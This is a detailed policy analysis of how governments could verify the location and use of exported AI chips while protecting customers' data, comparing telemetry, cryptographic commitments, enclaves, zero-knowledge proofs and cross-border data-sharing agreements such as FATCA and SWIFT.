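Chips that exchange training data normally belong to the same job, so their system groups those chips, then merges groups that occupy the same servers. From one minute of records, it found 19 training jobs spread over 2,880 chips. It then used the size and timing of each exchange to work out how the developer had divided the model and its data among the chips. On five jobs of 1,024 chips each, it identified every connection correctly, again from one minute of records.

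The researchers could check these results only on the company's internal jobs, because outside customers keep their configurations private. The results should worry those customers because the system could reconstruct the configurations they had hidden.

*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) helps explain why network traffic can reveal a model's design. Anyone who knows a model's architecture and how its developer divides it among chips can calculate the traffic between each pair of chips without running the model. Someone who sees the traffic can work backward to narrow down the possible designs. This requires records of which chips communicated with which, and a building's total network traffic would reveal far less.

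Traffic between a model and its users can also leak information. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examines how the timing of encrypted replies can help identify the model and the type of question. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrates ways to identify programs and simple AI models from activity on the connection between Nvidia chips inside a server. One of its attacks works only if the operator has enabled the chips' performance counters, so collecting more telemetry can create a security weakness.

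An observer may not need any of these techniques to estimate the size of a run. Suppose an AI developer in Lyon uses 1,024 H100s for 30 days. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. The total is:

1,024 × 990 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data, according to a common rule of thumb. If the developer used 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have roughly 90 billion parameters. Many developers now use more data, so the real model might be smaller. Even so, a competitor could make a useful estimate of the model's size from a chip count and two dates.

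The estimate is reliable only if the customer isn't trying to mislead anyone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a verifier could miss if it knew only total power use and what the operator had declared. In the worst case for Nvidia's A100, the hidden work could equal 116% of the machine's declared capacity, because it could use a less demanding number format than the declared work. The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier had much more information and could rerun the declared work, but rerunning it would normally require the customer's code and data. Coarse telemetry can therefore miss work that dishonest customers hide, even though it can reveal a good deal about honest ones.

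### When the operator cannot see the work

Normally, a cloud company's administrators control the software beneath a customer's programs and could use it to read the customer's data. Confidential computing uses hardware protections to prevent this. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The server's processor and GPU set up a protected environment and encrypt data that travels between them.
2. The chips sign attestation evidence showing that they are genuine and that the protection is on.
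3. The customer checks the evidence and only then sends the key that unlocks its model and data.
4. The job runs inside the protected environment, where the operator cannot read it.

The operator can still count the chips, see which account is using them and measure the power they draw. But it cannot inspect the code or the training data, and it might not see job names or individual users if the customer manages its own jobs. An operator required to report those details cannot also promise that it can't see them, unless the customer or software inside the protected environment produces the report.

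Some customers limit what the operator can see even without encryption. CoreWeave provides OpenAI with "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which OpenAI runs its own software. Under their contract, CoreWeave has no right to examine OpenAI's data to check whether particular legal requirements apply to that data.

Whether this causes a conflict depends on the duty. An operator can apply the November rule's computing threshold without seeing any workload, and might need only a signed declaration from the customer to apply the rule's exception for recommender systems.

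The rules on military intelligence and weapons are harder to comply with because they do not excuse deliberate ignorance. Offering confidential computing to every customer as a security feature probably wouldn't count as deliberate ignorance. An operator that moved a suspicious customer onto it to avoid seeing what the customer did would have a much weaker defense.

G42's plan to track every token would be hard to combine with confidential computing, because the work would not be confidential if G42's staff or American officials could read the tokens. G42 could run the tracker inside the protected environment and release only totals, but customers would then have to trust the tracker.

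When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, Nvidia replied that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. Nvidia now plans to require telemetry from neoclouds outside the United States. Its Fleet Intelligence attestation service uses its confidential computing technology but does not cover machines running in confidential computing mode. Unless Nvidia makes an exception or finds another method, a neocloud may have to choose between following Nvidia's advice and meeting the monitoring requirement.

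An outside power meter should still work, because a chip draws electricity even when its data is encrypted. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the normal current of one H200 and looked for departures from it. The method detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds. However, the test model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

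With this approach, the verifier doesn't have to read the customer's files, but it has to keep a recording of the customer's normal work, which must itself be kept secret. An incomplete recording can also cause false alarms. When Kimpson left out the current of an idle chip, the monitor sounded an alarm almost continuously while the chip was idle. A customer that changed its software might therefore have to tell the verifier in advance or face an investigation.

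### Sites with no outside connection

Defense agencies and some companies run their most sensitive systems on networks with no link to the internet. Chips on these networks cannot answer pings or send attestation evidence to Nvidia's service, so a remote verifier could mistake them for smuggled ones.

A one-way link could let temperature readings out without letting attackers in, but attestation and pings both normally need a request from outside. An inspector could bring a one-time number into the building, have each chip sign it and leave with the signatures. The inspector's presence would establish the chips' location, making a timing check unnecessary. But the inspector would need permission to enter a classified site, and the evidence would show only where the chips were that day.

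### What customers would need from a verification system

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that monitoring designs protect chip owners' privacy and intellectual property, and warns that governments could misuse poorly designed systems for surveillance. The contracts and experiments suggest more specific requirements, each of which would have a drawback for the verifier.

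| Requirement | Cost to the verifier |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of data fields, reporting intervals and permitted uses | It cannot quickly ask for something new when smugglers change their methods |
| Code that customers can inspect, with proof that the operator runs that version | People hiding work can study it too |
| No raw power, utilization or network traces leave the site | It loses detail or has to trust a calculation made there |
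| Customer names stay separate from machine readings | It needs another step to find out who was using a suspicious machine |
| Deletion after a short, fixed period | It cannot look back at older activity |
| Notice to the customer before disclosure | A suspect may have time to move chips or delete files |
| Another way to check confidential and isolated machines | It has to pay for visits and check less often |

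The limit on permitted uses mainly protects customers from the vendor. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip companies could benefit commercially from knowing how customers use their products, for example by enforcing rules that keep cheaper chips out of data centers. A customer might accept a report for export compliance but refuse to let the vendor use the same data to set prices or decide who gets the next chips.

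Rahman and Tajdari's experiments give some idea of how much publishing the code could help someone evade detection. When the person disguising the training knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, an improved version detected between 43% and 87% of the disguises that were new to it. Publishing the program that collects the data would be less risky than publishing the exact rules that trigger an alarm. Customers could inspect the collection program themselves and let an independent reviewer examine the alarm rules.

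Keeping raw traces on site would probably hinder a verifier that wants to detect training more than any other requirement. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that simulated readings from a whole facility revealed at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The method needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Since a training step takes about a second, a one-minute average would blend roughly 60 steps and remove the pattern. That would protect the customer, and it would barely hinder a verifier that only needed to check whether the chips were still there.

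Deleting utilization readings after a short time is easier to accept because investigators could still ask for the invoices and shipping records that US export rules require companies to keep. If an inspector found something suspicious, the operator could keep the relevant readings for that case and delete the rest on schedule.

Customers may also have to accept delayed notice in some investigations. Meta's contract already allows for laws that forbid CoreWeave to warn Meta of a disclosure, and OpenAI's contract does the same for confidential information in general. A reasonable compromise would require notice of routine reports but let a court postpone it when a warning could help a smuggler. The customer would then eventually learn of the disclosure, which an ordinary live feed to a vendor or government does not guarantee.

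## Verification designs that send less data abroad

A verifier can often examine a record inside the data center and send only a conclusion abroad. It can also ask a narrower question, which it can answer with less sensitive records. Designs range from exporting every log to exporting only proof of where the chips are.

IAPS sorts checks on exported chips by whether they verify the chip's location, its user or its use. Use is the hardest to verify. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in the code and data. Verifying a claim about what a customer trained therefore requires evidence from the training run itself, and the important choices are where to examine that evidence and how much of the result to send abroad.

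### One site for every design

The AI developer in Lyon described earlier used 1,024 H100s for 30 days, enough to train a model with roughly 90 billion parameters. Suppose a neocloud rents the developer these chips, which make up an entire site of 128 servers. The developer declares that it is training a general-purpose language model. BIS wants to check where the chips are, who is using them and whether the declaration is true. No published US rule requires proof of such a declaration, though a private license condition could.

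The comparison uses these assumptions. Each chip records nine readings a second, as in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, and each reading takes 4 bytes. The site also writes 10,000 lines of job logs a day, at 200 bytes a line. A signed message takes 200 bytes.

### Exporting the full logs

In the simplest design, the operator copies everything it records to BIS. The machine readings from Lyon would take up:

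1,024 chips × 9 readings × 2,592,000 seconds × 4 bytes ≈ 96 gigabytes

The job logs would add only about 60 megabytes, but they contain usernames and job names. From them, BIS could see which account used which chips at any moment. It could also run new analyses months later, which would help investigators but is what customers fear.

Operators already collect logs like these, so the design needs little new technology, but BIS would have to trust that the operator had not changed them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current GPUs expose only limited trusted telemetry, so sending more data abroad would not necessarily provide better evidence.

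Even 96 gigabytes of accurate readings would not show what text the developer trained on. BIS would need content (class 5) for that. One copy of the model's weights would add another 180 gigabytes, at 2 bytes per parameter.

### Reporting totals

The operator could instead add up the readings itself and send BIS a daily summary. The summary might give the number of chips running, the total computing power used, and the name and headquarters country of each customer's parent company. At one kilobyte a day, the summaries would total 30 kilobytes over 30 days.

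Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a scheme that would rely on reports like these. BIS would allow larger exports of chips with approved security features, and exporters would regularly report whether the chips still met the terms. One possible feature is metering, in which a chip measures how much computation it does.

Without metering, BIS has to trust the operator's calculations. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware could produce verifiable measurements of a workload's size or its hours of operation, but they list protection against tampering as an open problem.

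The Lyon total would be about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That fits the declared model, but it fits many other models equally well.

A site's total usage also hides each customer's usage only if it combines several customers. The Lyon site has one customer, so its total is the developer's own usage. Even at a shared site, a 40% drop on the day one customer leaves would reveal roughly how much that customer had been using. Reporting monthly totals or broad ranges would hide more.

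The operator could also replace the customers' names with a statement that no customer has a parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. Someone would still have to read the ownership documents, because no calculation can show that a company register is accurate.

### Keeping the logs at home under a commitment

A commitment lets an operator keep a log private but prevents the operator from changing it later undetected. The operator runs the log through a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and sends only the fingerprint abroad.

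A toy hash function shows the idea. Take the log entry "job 88213, 512 chips, 9 hours". Divide the first number by 9,973 and keep the remainder. For each later number, multiply the previous result by 31, add the new number, and again keep the remainder after dividing by 9,973:

88,213 → 8,429

31 × 8,429 + 512 = 261,811 → 2,513

31 × 2,513 + 9 = 77,912 → 8,101

The operator sends BIS the number 8,101. If it later claims the job used only 256 chips, the same calculation gives 165, so the auditor knows the entry has changed.

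The toy function has only 9,973 possible results, so many entries share a fingerprint. A real function such as SHA-256 has 2<sup>256</sup> possible results and produces 32-byte fingerprints. Operators need to add a long secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could try every plausible job number, chip count and duration until the fingerprint matched.

#### A sampled audit in Lyon

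1. Every hour, each server saves its readings and job records as one block on local storage. That makes 3,072 blocks a day across the site.
2. The operator hashes each block, then hashes the results together in pairs until one fingerprint remains for the whole day. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.
3. It sends the daily fingerprint to the auditor. Thirty of them take 960 bytes.
4. At the end of the month, the auditor picks blocks at random.
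5. The operator opens those blocks and supplies the 12 hashes that connect each one to its daily fingerprint. The auditor repeats the calculation and reads the block.

The operator must commit before it knows which blocks the auditor will choose. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for verifying training, uses the same order, recording commitments on a blockchain and then choosing intervals at random after training has finished.

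Suppose 1% of the month's blocks contradict the developer's declaration. The chance that a sample of 230 blocks includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99<sup>230</sup> ≈ 90%

Each block holds about 1 megabyte, so the auditor would read about 238 megabytes, or 0.25% of the logs.

*OVIG* does not keep data private once someone opens it in a dispute, so it matters who reads the data and where. If a French auditor reads the blocks in Lyon and reports only whether they match, no log leaves the country. If a BIS official reads them in Lyon, French and EU disclosure rules could still apply even though the data has not crossed a border.

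The operator must also keep the logs until the audit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests storing sensitive data for only a few days where possible, encrypting it in the owner's own jurisdiction, or letting large customers keep their own records. Indian rules will generally require companies to erase such logs after one year, which would leave ample time for a monthly audit.

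#### Committing to the model itself

Hashing is mature technology, but a commitment shows only that a log has not changed since the operator hashed it, not that the log was accurate to begin with. Shavit proposes having the chip's firmware create the record instead. At random times, the firmware would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory to the operator's storage and keep a hash of the copy for inspectors.

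If an inspector wants to detect a run with probability *p*, the number of chips to examine is at least:

ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*(1 − *e*<sup>−*fT*</sup>))

Here *q* is the share of the site's chips that took part in the run, *f* is the number of snapshots per chip per day, and *T* is the number of days. The term in the inner brackets is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot. With Shavit's rate of 0.1 snapshots a day, this chance is about 95% over 30 days. An inspector would need to examine 24 of the 1,024 Lyon chips to have a 90% chance of detecting a run that used a tenth of them.

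The hash of a snapshot doesn't show which code and data produced the weights. The developer has to show that separately, so it must save a history of the training run, including copies of the model that can each take up terabytes. Shavit also has no simple way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would need exemptions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this kind of proof as still needing research and development.

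### Classifying the work on site

A program in the data center can use the chips' power, memory use and other measurements to determine whether the chips are training a model, and send only the result abroad. One signed result a day from Lyon would total 6 kilobytes a month, while the 96 gigabytes of measurements would stay there.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier shows that the basic method works. It caught at least 99.6% of the training they spread over several GPUs. Their largest tests used eight GPUs, and no one has published a comparable test on 1,024.

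Both sides have to trust that the site is running the agreed program and that its inputs are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware would stop an operator from switching off or altering the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid that assumption by measuring the chip's power from outside, but then the verifier has to install and protect the sensors.

False alarms could be a bigger problem at this scale. Kimpson's current sensor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if every chip in Lyon had the same rate, the month's total would be:

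1,024 × 720 hours ÷ 8.8 ≈ 84,000 false alarms

The site would need a rule for combining the chips' results, such as reporting only when hundreds of chips appear to be training together. Researchers would have to test such a rule on real clusters, because chips running the same software may all cause the same false alarm. Kimpson also recommends running a known training job from time to time to check that the monitor still detects it.

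BIS would learn little from a verdict of "training" for the Lyon developer, which has already declared that it trains models. It would learn much more from the verdict on a site whose operator had promised only to run finished models. Neither verdict would show what a model was for.

### Checking the training inside an inspected enclave

To test the declaration itself, a verifier has to examine the developer's code, data and weights. An enclave is a protected computing environment that can do this without showing them to the verifier. The check could work as follows, adapting a procedure from Shavit:

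1. During training, the developer saves its code, its data in the order used and regular copies of the weights. It gives the verifier hashes of them.
2. The verifier chooses parts of the training run at random.
3. The developer loads those parts into the enclave, which checks them against the hashes.
4. The enclave repeats each part from one saved copy of the weights and compares the result with the next copy. It allows small differences, because the same training steps rarely give exactly the same numbers twice.
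5. The enclave runs agreed tests, for example on the kind of data the developer used, and outputs "pass" or "fail".

Repeating 1% of the Lyon run would take about 307 chip-days, or nearly five days on 64 H100s. The only data sent abroad would be one signed 200-byte verdict.

#### Who guards the enclave

The enclave could run on ordinary AI chips through confidential computing. This requires both governments to trust the chip's designer, which may be hard for an importing country if the designer is American. Baker and colleagues also doubt that current chips are secure enough, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology.

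The alternative is a separate cluster with no internet connection that both sides inspect and guard. In the Lyon example, the US side would supply the machines and make sure nobody had altered them. The French side would control the room and everything that left it, including the inspectors' storage devices. Each government would then protect what it cared about most without trusting the other's staff.

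Parts of this already exist. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, but that is far from a working inspection system for exported chips. Shavit describes current methods for checking a training history as rules of thumb without proven guarantees, so passing such a check would be strong evidence but not proof.

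A pass would also cover only the work the developer declared. To look for undeclared work, Baker and colleagues would use power meters or similar sensors to estimate the chips' total computing, then compare it with the declared jobs. Their designs are for thousands of chips running for several months, so governments might reasonably decide that the Lyon site is too small to justify the expense.

#### How much a verdict can leak

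The developer may worry that the verifier's tests will extract its secrets. Baker and colleagues point out that a test with a yes-or-no output can reveal very little. The enclave could also let a test run the model but not read individual weights. An output of a few kilobytes would help the verifier understand a failure, but it could reveal an algorithm or some of the training data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

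A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement about data is true without revealing the data. The developer commits to its model, performs the required calculation and produces a proof that anyone can check, usually within seconds. The verifier doesn't have to trust an enclave or a chip company.

The obstacle is the time and memory needed to generate the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Those figures are for models of 3 billion to 13 billion parameters and a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to an existing model. The proof has to cover every intermediate number in the calculation, in arithmetic that AI chips handle inefficiently. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one step used about 2.9 terabytes of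 memory in total, and it ran on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software processed the model one layer at a time.

If the same ratio applied in Lyon, proving the whole run on the same chips would take:

30 days × 1,000 = 30,000 days, or about 82 years

The real figure would probably be worse, because the developer is training all of the model's weights.

Proofs about running a finished model are much closer to practical use. The fastest system that Xia and colleagues list, from the company Attestable, proves a 31-billion-parameter model's output at 53 tokens a second on one H100. A customer could use such a proof to show which model produced an answer, but BIS mostly wants to know what the chips were used to train.

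#### Proving what a model can do

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove training by testing the finished model instead. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts those texts, or how it scores on another agreed measure.

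Proving the main operations for a 512-token text took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times come from benchmarks of the separate operations and exclude some of the work a complete proof would need, but they suggest that such an audit could be practical.

The auditor would learn something about the model's abilities but not how the developer trained it. The proof also would not show that the committed model was trained on the Lyon chips. BIS could link the model to the chips if the chips' firmware had hashed the weights during training, as Shavit proposes.

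Another approach is to prove the connection between the data and the model once, then answer later questions about them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit. It still has to prove the training first, which takes the most computation.

### Location replies alone

If BIS only needs to know whether the chips are still near Lyon, none of the developer's code, data or usage records has to leave the site. One signed timing reply per chip per day would take up:

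1,024 × 30 × 200 bytes ≈ 6 megabytes

Burga's draft rule gives monthly checks as an example of a suitable frequency, which would reduce the total to about 205 kilobytes. The replies reveal little about an ordinary commercial site, but a defense ministry might consider even the number of chips in a region sensitive.

Location verification is the closest of the low-data designs to wide use because it can rely on functions that advanced chips already have. BIS would have to trust the chips' keys and the timing servers, and it could not tell from the chips' replies who is using the chips or what they are training.

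### What leaves Lyon under each design

| Design | Sent abroad in 30 days | Records disclosed | What BIS could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | 96 gigabytes | Classes 1 to 4 | Who used which chips and when, and probably whether they trained a model |
| Totals | 30 kilobytes | Summaries of classes 1 to 3 | How much computing the customer used and where its parent is |
| Commitments and sampled audits | 960 bytes, plus 238 megabytes if the opened blocks go abroad | None until an audit, then classes 1, 2 and 4 for the sampled hours | Whether the sampled logs are unchanged and match the declaration |
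| On-site classification | 6 kilobytes | A verdict based on class 2 | Whether the chips were training a model each day |
| Inspected enclave | 200 bytes | A verdict based on class 5 | Whether the declared training passed the agreed tests |
| Zero-knowledge test of the finished model | Perhaps 200 kilobytes | A result based on class 5 | Whether a particular model has an agreed property |
| Location replies | 6 megabytes | Class 1 | Whether each chip is close enough to Lyon |

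The figure for the zero-knowledge test is based on an earlier system in Xia and colleagues' survey, whose proofs take less than 200 kilobytes.

The amount of data sent abroad is a poor guide to its sensitivity. Location replies are about 30,000 times larger than the enclave's verdict, but they reveal nothing about the developer's work. The enclave is the only design in the table that directly tests the declaration about training, and this test requires putting the developer's most valuable secrets into the enclave. A government that forbids foreign inspectors from influencing such a check could still accept location replies, but it could not expect those replies to satisfy a US demand for proof of how the chips are used.

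### When a yes or no is still sensitive

A yes-or-no answer can be personal data under the GDPR if the question is about a person. For example, the answer to "Did r.mehta run a job on more than 500 chips?" is information about Mehta. The same applies to a verdict about a machine that only one researcher uses.

The model may also contain personal information. Liang and colleagues suggest using their method to measure how well a model predicts a given text, because an unusually good score can indicate that the text was in the training data. If the text were a patient's medical record, a good score could suggest that the patient had been treated at the hospital that supplied the data. Both sides would therefore need to agree on which questions the verifier may ask and how large the answers may be.

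Confidential business information can leak in the same way. Answering "Is this company a customer?" would reveal a relationship that is confidential under some cloud contracts. Repeated answers can reveal more than a single answer. For example, daily verdicts from the classifier in Lyon would reveal when the training run began and ended, while one verdict at the end of the month would reveal less.

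A "fail" may be the most damaging result, since it could make suppliers avoid the developer before anyone knows what went wrong. It would also create pressure to disclose more. When a result is unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then conducting a focused investigation. If that is not enough, the tests could output more information, and eventually people might inspect the code directly.

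The low-data designs therefore limit the data sent abroad mainly as long as checks succeed. If the Lyon operator had agreed to send only verdicts and BIS asked for the job logs after a failed check, the operator would face the same EU restrictions as if it had planned to export the logs from the start.

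## Agreements that let governments share regulated data

A failed check is easier to handle if the two governments have already agreed who may see the job logs. Governments have made similar agreements for bank accounts, payment messages, audit files and criminal evidence. Without such an agreement, a company with conflicting orders has to persuade one government to give way, and in the United States it may be able to argue its case before a judge.

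### When foreign law forbids what a US court orders

In the leading case, *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court* (1987), people injured when a French-made plane crashed in Iowa sued two French state-owned manufacturers. They demanded documents through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before a US trial. The manufacturers replied that France's blocking statute made it a crime to comply. According to a 2026 opinion in the New York courts, the statute forbids French nationals to take part in foreign discovery except through the procedures of the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which one country's courts ask another's for evidence.

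The Supreme Court held that the Convention was optional and that a foreign blocking statute does not remove an American court's power to order disclosure. Judges should weigh five factors:

1. How important the documents are to the case
2. How specific the request is
3. Whether the information originated in the United States
4. Whether there is another way to get it
5. How far a refusal would harm important US interests, and how far disclosure would harm those of the foreign country

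US judges have mostly ordered disclosure. In a 2015 study by Geoffrey Sant, cited by JD Supra, each of the four factors that call for judgment favored US discovery at least four times as often as it weighed against it, and for two of them the ratio was ten to one. *Stuck in the Middle With You* (Campion, 2025) adds that US courts almost never accept the GDPR as a bar to disclosure, and that the documents' location is irrelevant if the company controls them. Sidley reports that in *AnywhereCommerce v. Ingenico*, a Massachusetts judge ordered American companies to produce documents over GDPR objections, even if the documents came from France. She left the French defendant's files out of the order to avoid possible duplication.

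A company is more likely to succeed in resisting discovery in a US court if it can show that it would be punished at home for complying. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Courts Order Discovery Despite Foreign Privacy Laws* describes a Malaysian bank that lost partly because it offered no evidence that Malaysia would prosecute it and the Malaysian government had not objected. An Indian operator with a written government order under rule 15 would have a stronger case than one that only cited the DPDP Act.

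Some recent decisions give more weight to foreign law. HaystackID's *Addressing Cross-Border Discovery* reports that a court refused some requests for data held in China in a securities case against the Chinese company DiDi. In *Behrens v. Arconic*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania considered several ways to get documents from France. A formal request through the French courts can take from four weeks to a year, or a commissioner authorized by France's justice ministry can first receive and review the documents in France.

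Opinio Juris' *Comity as Cover* (2026) objects that US courts treat these orders as mere procedure, although they can come close to coercing another state. A more practical problem for chip operators is that they may never get such a hearing. If BIS tried to enforce a subpoena in court, the operator could ask the judge to weigh the foreign law. But if the operator breaks a license condition, BIS can revoke the license or refuse the next application without going to court. An operator could therefore win the argument over a subpoena and still lose its supply of chips. Operators that need no license could also lose their supply, because they can't make a nervous American supplier sell to them.

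### Four precedents

#### FATCA: banks report to their own tax authority

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 requires foreign banks to report accounts held by US taxpayers. A bank that refuses can lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. Many banks could not report directly to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) because local privacy or bank secrecy law forbade it, so the US Treasury drafted the Model 1 agreement. Under it, the partner country passes a law requiring its banks to report to their own tax authority, which forwards the data to the IRS once a year.

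The agreement specifies the data to be shared: the customer's name, address and US taxpayer number, the account number, the bank's identity, the balance and certain income. Their tax treaties require both governments to keep this data confidential. A bank that reports locally counts as complying with the US law. If it makes serious errors, it has 18 months to correct them before the IRS stops treating it as compliant.

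India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and nearly every EU country have signed Model 1 agreements, so all four importers have already accepted the basic idea. European rulings on the agreements have been mixed. France's highest administrative court upheld France's agreement in 2019. Belgium's privacy regulator ruled against the Belgian transfers in 2023, lost on appeal, and in April 2025 again found that they violated the GDPR.

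These agreements also benefit from Article 96 of the GDPR, which preserves agreements that member states made before May 24, 2016 and that complied with EU law at the time. A new chip agreement would not have this protection and would need full GDPR safeguards from the start.

FATCA also shows that a government can receive data and still be unable to use it. In 2018 the Treasury's tax inspector general reported that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on the program and was still not prepared to enforce it. Many of the banks' reports were hard to match with tax returns because they lacked valid taxpayer numbers.

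#### SWIFT: Europol checks the request

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries messages between banks about international payments, including names, account numbers and amounts. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT messages by subpoena, as newspapers revealed in 2006. SWIFT later stopped storing its European messages in the United States, so the Treasury needed the EU's cooperation to keep obtaining them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010, and a revised one took effect that August.

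The Treasury sends each request to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible and explains why the data is necessary. If Europol approves, SWIFT sends the data in bulk to the Treasury without first passing it through a European authority.

Most of the safeguards apply after the data arrives. The Treasury may use it only against terrorism and must have a reason to suspect a link to terrorism before each search. It must delete unextracted data within five years. Independent overseers, including EU appointees in Washington, can review searches as they happen and block them.

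Europol's supervisory body reported in 2011 that the written requests were too general for Europol to check properly, and that US officials had given some of the explanation orally. The overseers seem to have been the stronger safeguard, because they could examine individual searches and stopped some of them. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, the European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission kept it in force.

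#### China: American inspectors in Hong Kong

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China denied it full access to auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing state secrets and sovereignty. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The two countries reached an arrangement on inspections in August 2022.

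Under the agreement, the PCAOB chose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials. Its inspectors could see complete audit files, but they could only view certain personal data, not take it away. The PCAOB said its inspectors could interview the auditors' staff directly, but China's securities regulator said American officials would obtain documents through the Chinese side, which would also take part in interviews.

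The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn. They inspected eight audits at two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven. In December the board declared that it had received complete access. This is the best evidence that inspections can work between governments that distrust each other, though the United States had to threaten to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges to get that access.

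#### CLOUD Act agreements: straight to the provider

The CLOUD Act, which can require American providers to hand over data stored abroad, also allows agreements between the US and other countries that let each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's providers. The data can include messages and stored files, and it goes first to the investigators. The UK's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024.

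Under the UK agreement, an order must concern a serious crime and target a specific person, account or device. A provider can object to the authorities that issued the order and then to its own government, which can block the order. The agreements also cannot require providers to be able to decrypt data, which would matter to a neocloud that offers confidential computing.

By October 2024, the UK had sent American providers more than 20,000 orders, while the US had sent British providers 63, according to a Justice Department report to Congress.

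An agreement like this could help BIS investigate a smuggler, since deliberate export violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, but it would not cover monthly customer lists. The US attorney general must also certify that a partner country protects privacy and civil liberties, a requirement that Saudi Arabia and the UAE could have difficulty meeting. The EU and the US began negotiating an agreement in 2019.

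### Terms that could carry over to chips

The most valuable term in FATCA treats a local report as compliance with US law. Without an equivalent for chips, an operator that reported to an authority in Berlin would still have to send BIS the original report. BIS would have to state in its licenses that the local report satisfies the condition. It could also give operators time to correct honest mistakes, though 18 months would be far too long when chips are missing.

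A closed list of fields could keep most of the sensitive data out of the exchange. A list for Germany might look like this:

| Record | How often it goes to a German authority | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| Chip serial numbers and approved sites | Monthly | All of it |
| Failed location checks | Within hours | The serial number and last confirmed site, within a day |
| Parent company and computing power of each large customer | Quarterly | The parent's name and country if it is in Macau or an embargoed country; otherwise a count |
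| Named owners, job logs and detailed utilization | Only in an investigation | An answer to a specific question, or the records if German and EU law allow it |

A fixed list of data fields is quick to use because officials do not have to review every report from scratch. But smugglers will look for whatever the list omits, so the governments would need a joint committee that could add a field within weeks. The importing country would want a veto over additions.

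#### A local authority as first recipient

The local authority could solve much of the legal problem because it would be a public body acting under local law. The GDPR and Saudi law both allow transfers between public bodies with suitable safeguards.

FATCA's timetable would be too slow for chips. Under the standard schedule, the IRS receives each year's data by the end of the following September. If a chip disappeared on January 2, 2027, BIS might not learn of it until September 30, 2028, almost 21 months later. The authority would have to forward routine records automatically and treat a missing chip as an emergency. Even a one-day delay might be too long to stop servers from leaving by air, though investigators would still have fairly recent evidence to follow.

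US officials may also doubt that the local authority would report a company its own government cares about, such as Humain or G42. The hash commitments described earlier could help. If the operator sent BIS a hash of each report on the same day it sent the report to the local authority, BIS would notice if someone later changed a report or if one failed to arrive. BIS would still want signed replies from the chips and occasional inspections to catch reports that were false from the start.

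#### Purpose limits and oversight in Washington

The importing country may worry most about what US agencies do with the records later. A purpose limit could allow agencies to use the records only to enforce chip export rules, and not for trade negotiations, tax cases or general intelligence work. The limit would not slow enforcement, but a foreign government could not easily tell whether US officials were obeying it. US law protects export licensing information from public release but lets agencies share relevant information with one another and with Congress.

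An agreement modeled on the SWIFT agreement could put overseers from the importing country inside BIS, with access to a log of every search. BIS might resist this more than the Treasury did, because its files also contain information about the importing country's companies. A weaker version would let the overseers examine only searches of records sent under the new agreement.

#### An auditor that both governments certify

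An auditor could check the records faster than a tax office or privacy regulator with no experience of AI chips. CSET's proposal for a third-party auditor certified by BIS would satisfy the US government but perhaps not the Indian government. Both governments could instead certify the auditor, which would keep its staff and servers in the importing country.

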